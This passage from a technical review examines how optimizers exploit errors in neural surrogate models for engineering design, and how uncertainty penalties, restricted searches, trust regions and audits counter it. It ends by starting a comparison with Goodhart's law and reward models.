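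Neither a very small ranking error nor a high R² guarantees a good selection. If 10 of 1,000 designs are near-optimal and the surrogate's only mistake is to rank one bad design first, it misorders just 10 of the 9,900 pairs that contain one near-optimal design and one worse design. That is an error of 0.1%, but the optimizer selects the bad design. The theory also assumes that the search finds the surrogate's highest point, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a real search may fail even when the overall ranking is correct.

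Qian and colleagues' proofs about accuracy along the optimizer's path avoid this problem. One covers gradient descent on convex functions, which have no false local minima. It requires both the surrogate's values and its gradients to be accurate along the path. Conservative training also concentrates on designs that a search is likely to reach, but it lacks their true scores, so it can only lower the predictions there, not make them accurate.

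## Can the search be kept where the surrogate is reliable?

Designers can restrict the search instead of changing the surrogate. They can penalize designs whose predictions are uncertain, keep the search within a set distance of the training data, or limit it to designs that are likely under a generative model. These restrictions can prevent severe failures, but they depend on an estimate of where the surrogate is reliable, and that estimate can be wrong. A strict limit can also exclude designs better than any in the data.

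### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Suppose the surrogate returns a predicted drag s(x) and an estimate σ(x) of the standard deviation of its own error. The optimizer can then minimize

s(x) + w · σ(x)

instead of s(x) alone. The weight w sets how much predicted performance the designer will give up for certainty. Engineers call this a confidence-bound objective, because the sum is the upper end of a range that should contain the true drag. When a higher score is better, the optimizer maximizes s(x) − w · σ(x).

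Wing A has a predicted drag of 200 counts with σ = 12, and wing B has a predicted drag of 206 counts with σ = 2. An optimizer that minimizes predicted drag plus wσ selects A when w = 0. When w = 1, the totals are 212 for A and 208 for B, so it selects B. The choice changes at w = 0.6, where both totals are 207.2.

If these were the only two candidates and both predictions were unbiased, choosing B would give up 6 counts on average. The penalty is more useful when the optimizer compares many designs. In the earlier example, with 1,000 designs near the data (σ = 1) and ten equally good distant ones (σ = 3), an optimizer without a penalty selected a distant design about three-quarters of the time. The highest overestimate averages 3.2 among the designs near the data and 4.6 among the distant ones. The penalty lowers these to 3.2 − w and 4.6 − 3w, which are equal at w ≈ 0.7. With w = 2, the optimizer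 selects a design near the data more than 90% of the time.

The penalty also gives a guarantee if the surrogate's error is at most w · σ(x) at every design. Let f be the true drag, b the truly best design and c the selected one. Then

f(c) ≤ s(c) + w · σ(c) ≤ s(b) + w · σ(b) ≤ f(b) + 2w · σ(b)

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the optimizer chose c. The regret is therefore at most 2w · σ(b), which depends on the uncertainty at the best design, b, and not at the selected one, c. This bound holds even if the surrogate is badly wrong far from the data, as long as σ is large there. But if the best design is far from the data, σ(b) is large and the guarantee is weak.

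In practice, σ usually comes from the disagreement among several networks, or among several versions of one network's prediction. Yang and colleagues used the second approach in the airfoil search that achieved most of the drag reduction found with CFD alone.

### Keeping designs close to the data

A simpler restriction keeps every design variable within its range in the training data. *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method* (Ren and Padilla, 2020) uses a penalty called a boundary loss for this purpose. The neural-adjoint method solves inverse problems, which involve finding a design that produces a given response, by running a gradient-based search on a neural surrogate. The paper reports that the boundary loss improved the results dramatically and made the method the best, or nearly the best, on all its benchmarks.

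How well such a penalty works depends on how closely it matches the growth of the surrogate's error. In the first worked example, the data end at x = 0.4 and the surrogate continues upwards in a straight line. Suppose the optimizer subtracts λ(x − 0.4)² from the prediction beyond that point. With λ = 0.5, the optimizer still goes to x = 1, the worst design. With λ = 40, it stops at x = 0.41 and gains almost nothing. With λ = 4, it finds the best design, x = 0.5, because the surrogate's error beyond the data equals 4(x − 0.4)². A designer who has only the training data cannot tell which of these weights is right.

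Limits on individual variables also fail to exclude unusual combinations of values. In the power-module study, the surrogate made its largest test errors on modules with thin ceramic and thick copper, although each thickness was within its normal range. Measuring the distance to the nearest training designs can detect such cases.

In a revised version of *A Neural Surrogate-Enhanced Multi-Method Framework for Robust Wing Design Optimization*, Lipaei and Sabzikari (2025) limit how far glider wings can be from the training data. They describe each wing and flight condition by 12 numbers on a common scale and calculate the average distance to the 20 nearest of 73,000 training points. The search rejects a wing if this distance exceeds 1.38 at any of three speeds. About 5% of ordinary designs exceed the limit.

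The distance limit made little difference in this search. It rejected 18% of the 16,384 candidate wings, but nearly all of those also failed another requirement. Removing the limit raised the number of acceptable wings only from 2,998 to 3,077. All the candidates came from inside the training ranges, so the test does not show how much a distance limit would help with an optimizer that would otherwise move outside the training data.

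The original version of the study did let the search go outside the range of the training data. Five optimizers each selected a wing under two sets of limits, and Lipaei and Sabzikari then simulated the selected wings. The drag predictions were all within 5% of the simulated values when the limits were fairly close to the training ranges, but the errors reached 20% when the limits allowed much longer and narrower wings.

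Distance from the training data was only a rough guide to these errors, however. In the wider search, a particle swarm and a genetic algorithm both produced wings with a half-span of 11 metres and a root chord below 0.4 metres, while the training data stopped at 10 metres and 0.6 metres. The prediction error was 20% for the swarm's wing and 5% for the other. Four of the five wings in the wider search had less drag than predicted, so most of these errors made the designs look worse than they were.

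Distances become less informative as the number of variables grows. For the glider wings, the limit is only 16% larger than the median distance for ordinary designs. Suppose each training design consists of 2,048 independent standard normal variables. The distance between two training designs is then about √(2 × 2,048) = 64, and rarely differs from that by more than 3. The design with every variable at zero is only about √2,048 = 45 from each training design, closer than they are to one another, so any sensible distance limit would accept it. But this design is roughly their average, and the average of many car descriptions may not decode to a usable car.

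### Searching among plausible designs

A generative model learns to produce new designs that resemble its training data, so it can reject combinations that a distance limit would accept. Conditioning by adaptive sampling, which did well on most Design-Bench tasks but badly on Hopper, combines such a model with the surrogate through Bayes' rule:

p(x | x meets the target) ∝ p(x) · P(x meets the target)

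Here p(x) is the generative model's probability density for the design, and the surrogate estimates the probability that the design meets the target. The method draws designs, gives more weight to those for which the product of these two values is high, refits the generative model to the weighted designs and repeats. Suppose the surrogate gives an odd design a 99% chance of meeting the target and a familiar one a 1% chance. If the odd design is a million times less likely under the generative model, the product is still about 10,000 times higher for the familiar one.

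Diffusion and flow-matching models turn random noise into a design through many small steps. With guidance, each step also moves the design towards a better predicted score. Seiler and colleagues point out that strong guidance pushes designs out of the plausible region, while weak guidance hardly improves them.

Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *ROOT*, train a generative model that starts from a poor design instead of from noise and turns it into a better one. Training requires pairs of poor and good designs, but an offline dataset may contain few good ones. They therefore fit several Gaussian processes to the data with different settings and take low-scoring and high-scoring designs from each. For a good design x₀ and a poor one x_T, the model learns from random paths on which the design at step t has mean and variance

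x₀(1 − t/T) + x_T(t/T) and (t/T)(1 − t/T)

The paths are fixed at both ends and most random at the midpoint. The trained model produces new candidates starting from the best known designs. Dao and colleagues report a significant improvement over earlier methods on a wide range of benchmarks.

The good designs used in training are optima of fitted models, so some of them may be spurious. The Gaussian processes limit this risk because their predictions return to the average far from the data. With the type of Gaussian process that ROOT uses, a training design's influence falls as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance from it and ℓ is a setting called the length scale. At a distance of three length scales, about 1% of the influence remains. This decay acts as a soft limit, set by ℓ, on how far from the data the high-scoring designs can be.

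### Flow-corrected shape optimization

In a method published in August 2026, Seiler and colleagues alternate between improving a design and making it plausible again. For cars, each round works as follows:

1. Take 20 gradient steps on the 2,048 numbers that describe the car to reduce its predicted drag.
2. Mix the result with random noise, in proportions of 80% to 20%, to blur unrealistic details.
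3. Use a flow-matching model to turn the noisy description back into a plausible car in 20 small steps.

The flow-matching model receives the predicted drag from step 1 as an input, so its correction moves the design toward a plausible car with that drag. Without this kind of guidance, the correction undoes much of the improvement. In a test where the target was to reduce the volume of chairs by 70%, the unguided version took 738 training cycles on average, compared with 335 for the guided version. The unguided version also failed to reach the target within 1,000 cycles for 30% of the chairs.

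A simple calculation shows which changes the correction removes. Suppose that the training designs vary along some direction according to a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation v, and that the gradient steps have moved a design to z. A perfectly trained flow-matching model without guidance would return it, on average, to

0.8v · z / √(0.8²v² + 0.2²)

If v = 1, this is 0.97z, so the correction keeps 97% of the change. If v = 0.01, it is 0.04z, so the correction removes 96%. That suits the car data, because the training cars never vary in most directions. But the correction barely restrains a search that goes too far in a direction where the cars do vary. With v = 1, it would move a design that is 10 standard deviations from the mean back to only 9.7.

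The table compares flow correction with three other methods that use generative models. It is based on the CFD check mentioned earlier, which covered 20 cars per method with a predicted drag reduction of 30%. The realism score compares images of the optimized cars with images of cars from the dataset, and a lower score is better.

| Method | Simulated drag reduction | Average surrogate error in drag coefficient | Realism score | Time per car |
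|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided flow matching | 20.6% | 0.052 | 100 | 15 s |
| Guided flow matching with extra regularization (ICTM) | 21.0% | 0.049 | 102 | 55 s |
| Gradient descent with a realism penalty (SGO) | 19.3% | 0.045 | 108 | 3 min 55 s |
| Flow correction | 17.4% | 0.041 | 89 | 3 min 12 s |

The other three methods did produce cars with less drag, according to the simulation. Some of these cars were useless because they had turned into smooth blobs or their wheels had merged into the bodywork, but the surrogate's prediction of lower drag was correct. Part of the problem was therefore the objective, which did not require wheels. The generative model added that requirement indirectly by favouring shapes that look like existing cars.

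Whether flow correction reduced surrogate exploitation is less clear. Flow correction had the smallest average error in the drag coefficient, but its simulated drag reduction fell furthest short of the predicted 30%. Both can be true if the surrogate overestimated the drag of some cars designed with the other methods, because those errors would increase the average error but not the shortfall.

The failed simulations may also have affected the comparison. The paper does not say how its averages treat them, but the averages probably leave out the worst shapes, which would favour the methods that produced the most of those shapes.

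Seiler and colleagues partly blame the shortfall on friction, which the surrogate leaves out. If friction stayed constant and explained the whole shortfall, it would have to make up between 30% and 42% of the original drag, depending on the method. But elsewhere they describe friction as negligible for cars. Unless that description is wrong, most of the shortfall must come from errors in the predicted pressure drag.

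The paper's other tests calculate a shape's volume or stiffness without a learned performance model, so they measure realism rather than prediction error. Flow correction did about as well as the other methods on chairs described by 256 numbers. It had the best realism scores with Hunyuan3D, a much larger model that describes each object with 262,144 numbers.

### Can the optimizer exploit the safeguard?

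As with the shrinkage correction, an optimizer that minimizes s(x) + w · σ(x) favours designs whose uncertainty is underestimated. Disagreement among networks can underestimate uncertainty because, like a control score, it reveals only the errors that the networks do not share.

Suppose that five surrogates all fit the data in the first worked example perfectly up to x = 0.4 and then continue in straight lines with slopes of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. At x = 1, their average prediction is 1.44 and the standard deviation among them is 0.047. The true value is 0, so the error is about 30 times the estimated uncertainty. The penalized score is

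0.96 + (0.8 − 0.079w)(x − 0.4)

which keeps rising with x unless w is greater than about 10. With a typical weight of 2, the optimizer still selects the worst design in the range.

A generative model does not remove this weakness, because the surrogate can still overrate a plausible car. In flow-corrected optimization, the correction also uses the surrogate's predicted drag. If that prediction is too low, the correction moves the design toward a car with the wrong drag.

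Lipaei and Sabzikari provide some of the little direct evidence on how uncertainty estimates behave at selected designs. They used five networks to predict 14 aerodynamic quantities, then corrected the uncertainty estimates with conformal calibration on 15,000 designs kept out of training. For each design, they divided the error in each quantity by the sum of the networks' disagreement and a small constant, and recorded the largest of the 14 ratios. This largest ratio was below 3.34 for about 95% of the designs, so they multiplied that sum by 3.34 to set the range around each prediction. In effect, this uses data to choose the weight w.

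The researchers then simulated 20 selected wings at three speeds. The table shows how often the ranges contained all 14 simulated quantities at once. They chose the "extreme designs" test set from the edges of the data.

| Uncertainty estimate | Ordinary held-out designs | Extreme designs | Selected designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among networks, uncalibrated | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10 of 60 |
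| Calibrated | 94.7% | 73.8% | 58 of 60 |
| Calibrated separately by distance from the data | 95.0% | 91.1% | 58 of 60 |

If each range had a 95% chance of being correct and the 14 errors were independent, all the ranges would be correct 0.95¹⁴ = 49% of the time, so 49% is a fairer comparison for the uncalibrated result than 95%. The networks were still clearly overconfident, but they were about equally overconfident on ordinary designs, so the search does not seem to have caused the problem.

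Calibration largely corrected the problem, but two failures remained. In both, the simulated drag coefficient exceeded the predicted upper limit, by at most 1.6%. An optimizer that minimizes predicted drag would tend to select designs with errors in that direction.

This was a mild test of exploitation because the search screened a fixed list of wings instead of following the surrogate's gradient, and the researchers chose many of the 20 wings for variety. The statistical guarantee behind conformal calibration applies to new designs from the same distribution as the calibration designs. Lipaei and Sabzikari acknowledge that it does not cover designs chosen by a search. The 73.8% coverage on the extreme designs may better indicate what would happen with a stronger optimizer. Calibrating by distance raised this coverage to 91.1% but made the ranges for those designs 55% wider on average.

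### What a restricted search can miss

When Lipaei and Sabzikari applied the requirements to the average predictions, 9,409 glider wings were available to the optimizer. When they took the more cautious approach of requiring the whole 95% range to meet the requirements, only 2,998 were. They simulated only the 20 selected wings, so nobody knows how many of the rejected ones would have been acceptable. Some probably would have been, because the lift of the selected wings was always within 2.4% of its target and the requirement allowed 5%.

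For the cars, flow correction achieved 2 to 4 percentage points less simulated drag reduction than the other three methods, a small loss given that its designs kept their wheels. But a generative model trained on conventional cars would also steer the search away from an unconventional body that worked well, because it measures resemblance to known cars, not performance.

A restricted search can still find designs better than any in the data, since a generative model may combine familiar features in new ways. The restriction does the most harm when the best design needs a feature missing from the training data. A designer could loosen the restriction to reach that design, but this would also admit more spurious optima, and neither the surrogate nor the generative model was trained on data that would distinguish the good design from the spurious ones.

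## How should high-fidelity evaluations be spent to catch or prevent spurious optima?

A new high-fidelity evaluation can distinguish a good unfamiliar design from a spurious optimum, which neither conservative training nor a restricted search can do. Evaluations are most useful at the designs the search selects, because random checks rarely find the errors an optimizer finds. One evaluation is enough to measure the prediction gap of a single final design, but steering a search takes evaluations throughout, and deciding whether to trust a surrogate for many future designs can take a hundred or more.

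### Trust regions

In trust-region model management, which Alexandrov and colleagues described for engineering design in 1998, the optimizer may use the surrogate only within a distance Δ of the current design. It finds the best predicted design in that neighbourhood, the trust region. One high-fidelity evaluation of that design then gives the ratio

r = verified improvement / predicted improvement

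If the surrogate predicts a drag reduction of 20 counts and CFD confirms 5, then r = 5/20 = 0.25. The thresholds vary between versions of the method, but a typical set of rules is:

| Ratio r | Move to the new design? | Size of the next trust region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | No | Half |
| Above 0, up to 0.25 | Yes | Half |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Yes | Unchanged |
| 0.75 or more | Yes | Double |

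In the example, the optimizer keeps the 5 counts but searches only half as far in the next step. A fixed distance limit relies on the designer's guess about where the surrogate is reliable, whereas a trust region changes size in response to measured errors.

The method also corrects the surrogate each time the search moves. At the current design xₖ, the corrected surrogate is

s_c(x) = s(x) + [f(xₖ) − s(xₖ)] + [∇f(xₖ) − ∇s(xₖ)] · (x − xₖ)

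At x = xₖ the last term is zero, so the corrected prediction equals the true value f(xₖ). Its slope there is ∇s(xₖ) + ∇f(xₖ) − ∇s(xₖ), which simplifies to the true slope ∇f(xₖ).

The first worked example combines the rules and the correction. The true performance is 4x(1 − x), but beyond x = 0.4 the surrogate continues in a straight line towards the worst design, x = 1. The search starts at x = 0.4 with a trust region that reaches x = 1.

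| Current x | Δ | Proposed x | Predicted gain | Verified gain | r | Move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.480 | −0.960 | −2.00 | No |
| 0.400 | 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.240 | −0.120 | −0.50 | No |
| 0.400 | 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.550 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.030 | 0.0075 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.475 | 0.0375 | 0.5125 | 0.0075 | 0.0019 | 0.25 | Yes |

After five evaluations, the design's true value is 0.9994, and the maximum is 1. The method needs the slope correction because the uncorrected surrogate increases with x, while the true function decreases at x = 0.55. If the method corrected only the value, every later proposal would fail, and the search would stay at x = 0.55 while the trust region shrank towards zero.

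### What convergence proofs require

Shrinking the trust region eventually produces a successful step because two functions with the same value and slope at a point stay close near it. Let g be the true slope at the current design, and suppose that the slopes of the true function and the corrected surrogate change by at most L_f and L_s per unit of distance. At distance Δ, the functions differ by at most ½(L_f + L_s)Δ². For small Δ the predicted improvement is about gΔ, so r differs from 1 by at most about

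(L_f + L_s)Δ / 2g

In the third row of the table, L_f = 8, L_s = 0, Δ = 0.15 and g = 0.8. The formula gives 0.75, and the ratio falls short of 1 by exactly that amount. As Δ shrinks, the ratio approaches 1 unless g is zero.

Convergence proofs assume that the true function is smooth and cannot improve without limit, and that the surrogate's curvature stays below a fixed bound. They also require each step to achieve a fixed fraction of the predicted gain available from moving straight along the slope. Under these conditions, the true slope approaches zero, so the search settles where the true function is flat. This point is usually a local optimum, and a much better design may exist elsewhere.

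Exact slopes are not always available. Without an adjoint solver, estimating them for 20 design variables takes about 20 extra simulations at every new design. When exact slopes are unavailable, the proofs can use a weaker condition, that the model is "fully linear". *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* defines this to mean that, throughout the trust region, the error in value is at most a constant times Δ² and the error in slope is at most a constant times Δ, with the same constants at every step.

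An ordinary neural network does not meet this condition, because its error does not vanish as the region shrinks. The surrogate with the error 0.01 sin(100x) can have slope errors of up to 1 however small the region is. Correcting it at each design restores the guarantee, but the error's slope changes so quickly that Δ may have to shrink to around 0.01. At that scale the surrogate is little better than a straight line with the true slope.

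### A neural surrogate in a search that checks its steps

Checking every step prevents a surrogate from making the design worse, but does not guarantee that the surrogate saves evaluations. The same study, published in August 2026, tested this on 117 benchmark problems. The base method estimated slopes by changing one variable at a time and solved 67 problems to high accuracy. It solved 84 when a neural surrogate also proposed designs, which the method kept only if the true objective improved enough. When the surrogate's slopes replaced the estimated ones, the method solved 65.

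However, Py-BOBYQA, an established program that fits simple polynomial models to the evaluated points, solved 103 problems without a neural network. When the researchers attached their surrogate to a stronger trust-region method of their own, the number of solved problems fell from 88 to 86. They conclude that a surrogate can help only where the base method was failing to make progress.

The result shows that an improvement over a weak base method is poor evidence of a good optimizer. It doesn't show that neural surrogates are useless in larger design problems, because most of the problems had no more than 16 variables and none of the variants was tuned to compete with released software.

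The acceptance test can also fail if the simulation is noisy, because a lucky result can make a bad step look successful. On a simulated inventory problem, fixing the acceptance test reduced cost by 10.40 units, while adding the surrogate did not reduce it.

### Choosing where to evaluate next

A trust region keeps the search near one design. Infill can cover the whole design space, but the designer must choose where to evaluate. The simplest rule is to evaluate the design with the best prediction. This rule removes spurious optima one at a time, but it can stall, as in the earlier example where the refitted surrogate had its highest point at a design already in the data.

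Expected improvement, which Jones, Schonlau and Welch used in their 1998 work on expensive simulations, also considers how wrong each prediction might be. Suppose the designer wants a high score, the best verified score so far is f*, and the surrogate's prediction for a design is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ. An evaluation helps only if the result exceeds f*, so the expected improvement is

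E[max(Y − f*, 0)] = (m − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (m − f*)/σ

where Y is the unknown true score and Φ and φ are the standard normal probability and density from the section on the optimizer's curse. Suppose design A has a predicted score 1 point above the best verified one, with σ = 0.5. Design B has a predicted score 1 point below it, with σ = 4. The expected improvement is 1.00 for A and 1.15 for B, so the next evaluation goes to B, even though B will probably turn out worse than the best known design.

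This rule cannot stall by choosing the same design repeatedly. If the simulation is deterministic, σ is zero at a design already evaluated, and no improvement on f* is possible there.

Expected improvement rewards uncertainty, whereas a confidence-bound objective penalizes it. The first can be right for choosing infill points and the second for choosing the final design. A poor infill point uses one evaluation and produces useful data, but a poor final design may not work when built. A designer can reward uncertainty while evaluations remain and then select the best verified design.

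The rule still depends on a good estimate of σ. If the surrogate's σ for design B is 0.4 instead of 4, the expected improvement falls from 1.15 to 0.0008, and the search skips B. Overconfident networks can therefore make expected improvement behave much like the simpler rule.

### Retraining on a million new designs per round

When the simulator is fast enough, researchers can check a large sample of the designs a search produces. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, for instruments that use laser light to detect tiny distortions of space. The design variables include the positions and reflectivities of the mirrors. The simulator calculates the smallest distortion the detector can sense, so lower values are better. It also calculates the light power on each component, which must stay within hardware limits. Changing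 one mirror can alter the sensitivity by several orders of magnitude.

Their method works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on a million random designs, fewer than 5% of which meet the power limits.
2. Run 200,000 gradient-based searches on the surrogate, and save five designs from each, at steps 6, 48, 337, 2,352 and 16,384.
3. Simulate these million designs, add the results to the training data and retrain the surrogate.
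4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been five rounds of design.

Saving designs throughout the optimization means the new data cover the whole path, not just its end, where designs may already be much worse than earlier ones.

The table compares this method with a search that used the simulator directly for five days.

| Design variables | Best sensitivity, direct search | Best sensitivity, surrogate with retraining | Simulator runs, direct search | Simulator runs, surrogate with retraining |
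|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.25 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.07 × 10⁻²³ | 561 million | 6.6 million |
| 85 | 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.56 × 10⁻²⁴ | 189 million | 6.6 million |
| 169 | 1.68 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.92 × 10⁻²⁴ | 95 million | 6.6 million |

On the smallest system, the direct search found a design almost five times as sensitive as the surrogate-based method's best. On the two larger systems, the surrogate-based method's best design was more than 200 times as sensitive as the direct search's. The surrogate-based method took 16 and 26 hours on these two systems, including training. All the sensitivities come from the simulator, so surrogate errors do not inflate them.

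The direct search was at a disadvantage, however. The simulator does not provide derivatives, so each step on the largest system took 170 simulations, and the average search completed only 2,189 steps. A simulator with built-in derivatives would make direct search more competitive. The direct search also ran only 256 searches per system, compared with 200,000 per round for the surrogate.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues found that designs improved with each round, but they give no figure for the prediction gap, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing spurious optima. The approach also needs a fast simulator. Theirs takes 0.2 to 1.2 seconds per run, compared with 90 core-hours for the ShapeBench car.

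### Using the surrogate to start the solver

Engineers can also reduce the computation each high-fidelity evaluation needs. In *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate to predict the whole airflow around an airfoil. The CFD solver starts from that prediction and corrects it, and the optimizer receives the drag of the corrected flow.

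Let U be the predicted flow, a list of the pressure, velocity and other quantities in every grid cell. The residual R(U) measures how far the flow is from satisfying the solver's equations. Each step of Newton's method solves

J ΔU = −R(U)

for the correction ΔU, where J contains the slopes of the residual with respect to every number in U. The solver adds some or all of ΔU to the flow and repeats until the residual is small enough.

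Newton's method converges very quickly from a good starting point. To solve u² = 2, for example, a starting guess of 1.5 leads to 1.4167 and then 1.414216, so the error falls from 0.09 to 0.002 to 0.000002. From a poor starting point, the method can fail, which is why CFD solvers often use slower, more robust methods.

The surrogate's prediction is a good starting point for Newton's method. On one difficult airfoil, Newton's method converged from the prediction in 14 steps and 5.6 seconds, while a conventional method took 453 seconds from the same prediction. Newton's method failed when started from uniform flow or from a flow produced by 80 steps of the conventional method. The second flow had a smaller residual than the surrogate's prediction, so the size of the residual alone does not determine whether Newton's method will converge.

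Lei and colleagues tested the method on 3,409 airfoils generated during earlier optimizations, with 20,052 flow conditions in total. They measured each airfoil's distance from its five nearest training airfoils, and 98.1% of the optimization-generated airfoils lay beyond the 95th percentile for the training airfoils, compared with 10.2% of a randomly held-out set. This is direct evidence that an ordinary held-out test covers different designs from those an optimizer visits.

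On this benchmark, the better surrogate's drag error had a median of 7.5 counts and a mean of 14.8. After up to 15 Newton steps, the median fell to 0.001 counts, but the mean fell only to 2.9. The correction brought 90% of the errors below about 0.014 counts, so the remaining tenth must have averaged about 29. An engineer can use the residuals to identify calculations that have not converged, and run those in full.

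The researchers then used the method in an evolutionary search that minimized the average drag of two airfoils at three speeds. To save time, they allowed at most six Newton steps per calculation. The table gives the difference between the drag that guided the search and the fully converged CFD value for the designs selected in the final generation.

| Starting airfoil | Surrogate alone | Surrogate with Newton correction |
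|---|---|---|
| RAE2822 | 11.8 counts | 1.7 counts |
| OAT15A | 10.0 counts | 0.4 counts |

Evaluating a generation of 32 airfoils took 1,080 seconds with CFD, 70 seconds with the corrected surrogate and 29 seconds with the surrogate alone. The corrected search was 15.5 times as fast as CFD, although it used a graphics processor in addition to the same 72 processor cores. These times exclude the computation needed to generate the surrogate's dataset, which contains almost 100,000 CFD solutions.

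The evidence covers only steady flow, one fixed grid layout and two optimized airfoils. The method also corrected predictions for 48 cases of three-dimensional flying wings, but the researchers did not optimize those shapes. The method requires a surrogate that predicts everything the solver needs to start, so it cannot help when the surrogate returns only a drag value or when the high-fidelity evaluation is a laboratory experiment.

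### Auditing the designs that the surrogate selects

A designer who plans to use one surrogate for many selections may want to estimate in advance how often those selections will be bad. Checking random designs is a poor way to do this. Suppose the surrogate seriously overrates 1% of designs, these have the highest predictions, and each search picks the highest-predicted of 100 random candidates. A search then selects an overrated design whenever the 100 include at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, whereas checking random designs would put the failure rate at about 1%.

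To show from random checks that at most 1% of selections will fail, the designer would have to show that only about 0.01% of all designs are overrated. For 95% confidence, that takes about 30,000 checks without a failure. Ma and Zhao instead propose an audit that imitates the real search. The auditor draws a new pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to choose one, evaluates only that design, and repeats. About 300 rounds without a failure give the same assurance.

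Random checks can also make a safe surrogate look dangerous. In one experiment, a surrogate overrated 4.8% of random designs but never selected any of them when choosing from pools of 100 designs.

The audit can also set a floor that most selected designs should reach. With 120 rounds, the auditor uses the 12th-lowest verified value as the floor. If future pools come from the same source, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 20% of future selections will fall below it. This guarantee needs no assumptions about the surrogate, because a poor surrogate results in a low floor.

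Showing that the selected design is close to the best in its pool takes many more evaluations. With pools of 100 designs and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the audit needs at least 5,990. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, no other type of audit can give this guarantee with far fewer. Even a perfect surrogate may fail the audit, because each selected design is compared with a new random one, which may be better than everything in the original pool.

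### Keeping predictions out of the evidence

Audits and searches can both go wrong if researchers treat predictions as measurements. Ma and Zhao therefore propose a separation rule, under which researchers may use predictions to help choose which designs to try next but may draw conclusions about a design only from high-fidelity evaluations.

Their proof that the separation rule matters uses two designs with true values of 0 and 1, for which the surrogate predicts 1 and 0. If a program repeatedly adds these predictions to its data as if they were new measurements, the averages stay at 1 and 0 while the apparent uncertainty shrinks. The program eventually certifies the worse design without any real evaluations. The separation rule prevents a bad surrogate from making certified conclusions less reliable, though the surrogate can still waste evaluations.

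In one experiment, a search that followed the rule needed 94 evaluations to reach a target quality, compared with 204 for random search. A surrogate trained only on the worse half of the designs slowed the search. When the researchers trusted that surrogate without checking, its selection had a predicted score of 0.43 but a true score of 0.34.

### How well the audit worked

Ma and Zhao tested the audit on three problems with every true value known. Two involved choosing settings for machine-learning models, from 1,152 and 576 options, and the third choosing among 15,625 image classifiers. They trained 432 surrogates and checked how well several quality measures tracked the performance lost by following each surrogate's selections. With 120 rounds, the audit's measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with that loss, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for R². Some advantage is expected, since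 the audit imitates the selection process that causes the loss.

The audit and conformal calibration, the method that Lipaei and Sabzikari used for glider wings, each used 120 evaluations to set a floor that at most 20% of designs should fall below. The conformal floor worked about as intended on random designs, but in the worst case, 99% of selected designs fell below it. At most 15% of selected designs fell below the audit's floor in any case.

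On the image classifiers, selecting designs with an audited surrogate took 25 times fewer evaluations per top-1% design than drawing designs at random. When the evaluations used to train and audit the surrogate are also counted, it took 6 times fewer for a project that needs 25 such designs and 14 times fewer for one that needs 100. A smarter search without a surrogate would also beat random drawing, so the surrogate's real advantage may be smaller.

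If a surrogate fails the audit, the best way to spend more evaluations depends on what is wrong with it. In a test on artificial data, researchers took perfect predictions and raised some of them. Correcting the predictions from highest to lowest repaired the surrogate after 50 to 530 evaluations, while correcting them in random order had not repaired it after 6,400. But when the researchers trained a surrogate from scratch, it needed 1,800 training evaluations before it could pass if they always evaluated the designs with the highest predictions, compared with 600 if they chose designs at random. Evaluating only the highest predictions taught the surrogate too little about the rest of the design space.

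None of these experiments involved physical design, and the guarantees assume that each pool is an independent sample from a fixed source. A gradient-based or evolutionary search generates its own candidates, so an auditor would have to repeat the search from new random starts and evaluate each final design. Retraining the surrogate also invalidates the audit, so auditing doesn't combine easily with infill. An engineer who needs only one design would do better to simulate the selected one and use any remaining evaluations to improve it.

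### What to report about the final designs

A study should report the predicted and verified values of the selected design, along with the verified values of the starting design and the best design in the training data. These values show both the prediction gap and the real improvement. Ma and Zhao recommend reporting only verified values as results and using R² only during development. If the search ran several times, the study should list each run's error with its sign, because an average of absolute errors doesn't show whether the surrogate consistently made the selected designs look better than they were.

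Readers also need to know how many designs the researchers checked before choosing one. Choosing the best of 20 simulated designs is reasonable if the researchers disclose it and count all 20 simulations. If the evaluation is a noisy experiment, choosing the best result again favors designs that measured well by chance (the optimizer's curse), so the winner needs a fresh measurement.

High-fidelity evaluations should check the constraints as well as the objective, since a surrogate can also wrongly predict that a design meets a limit. Researchers should state whether they used the same simulation that generated the training data, because checking against that simulation cannot reveal its own errors. They should also report failed simulations, because leaving them out may remove the worst designs from the results.

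A study should count every high-fidelity evaluation, including those used for training, and compare its result with that of an established optimizer given the same number of evaluations. The ranking of two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* ranked its surrogate-assisted search ahead of a model-based method when it scored only its own variants, but adding a released solver reversed that order.

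The essential figures fit in three sentences, as in this invented example: "The surrogate predicted a drag reduction of 20 counts for the selected wing, but CFD gave 5. The best wing in the training data was already 3 counts better than the starting design. We used 1,000 CFD runs for training and 40 during the search, and a search with 1,040 CFD runs and no surrogate achieved a reduction of 12 counts."

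## How close is the parallel with Goodhart's law and reward models?

Surrogate exploitation is a case of Goodhart's law, and much of the statistics behind it also applies to reward models, the learned scoring models that developers use to train chatbots. In both fields, an optimizer raises a learned score while the true value rises less or even falls. But a designer usually wants one good design and can check its true value in a simulator, whereas a reward model stands in for human judgement and guides the training of a program that must answer many different requests.

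### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It uses "goal" for what someone wants and "proxy" for the measure that stands in for it.

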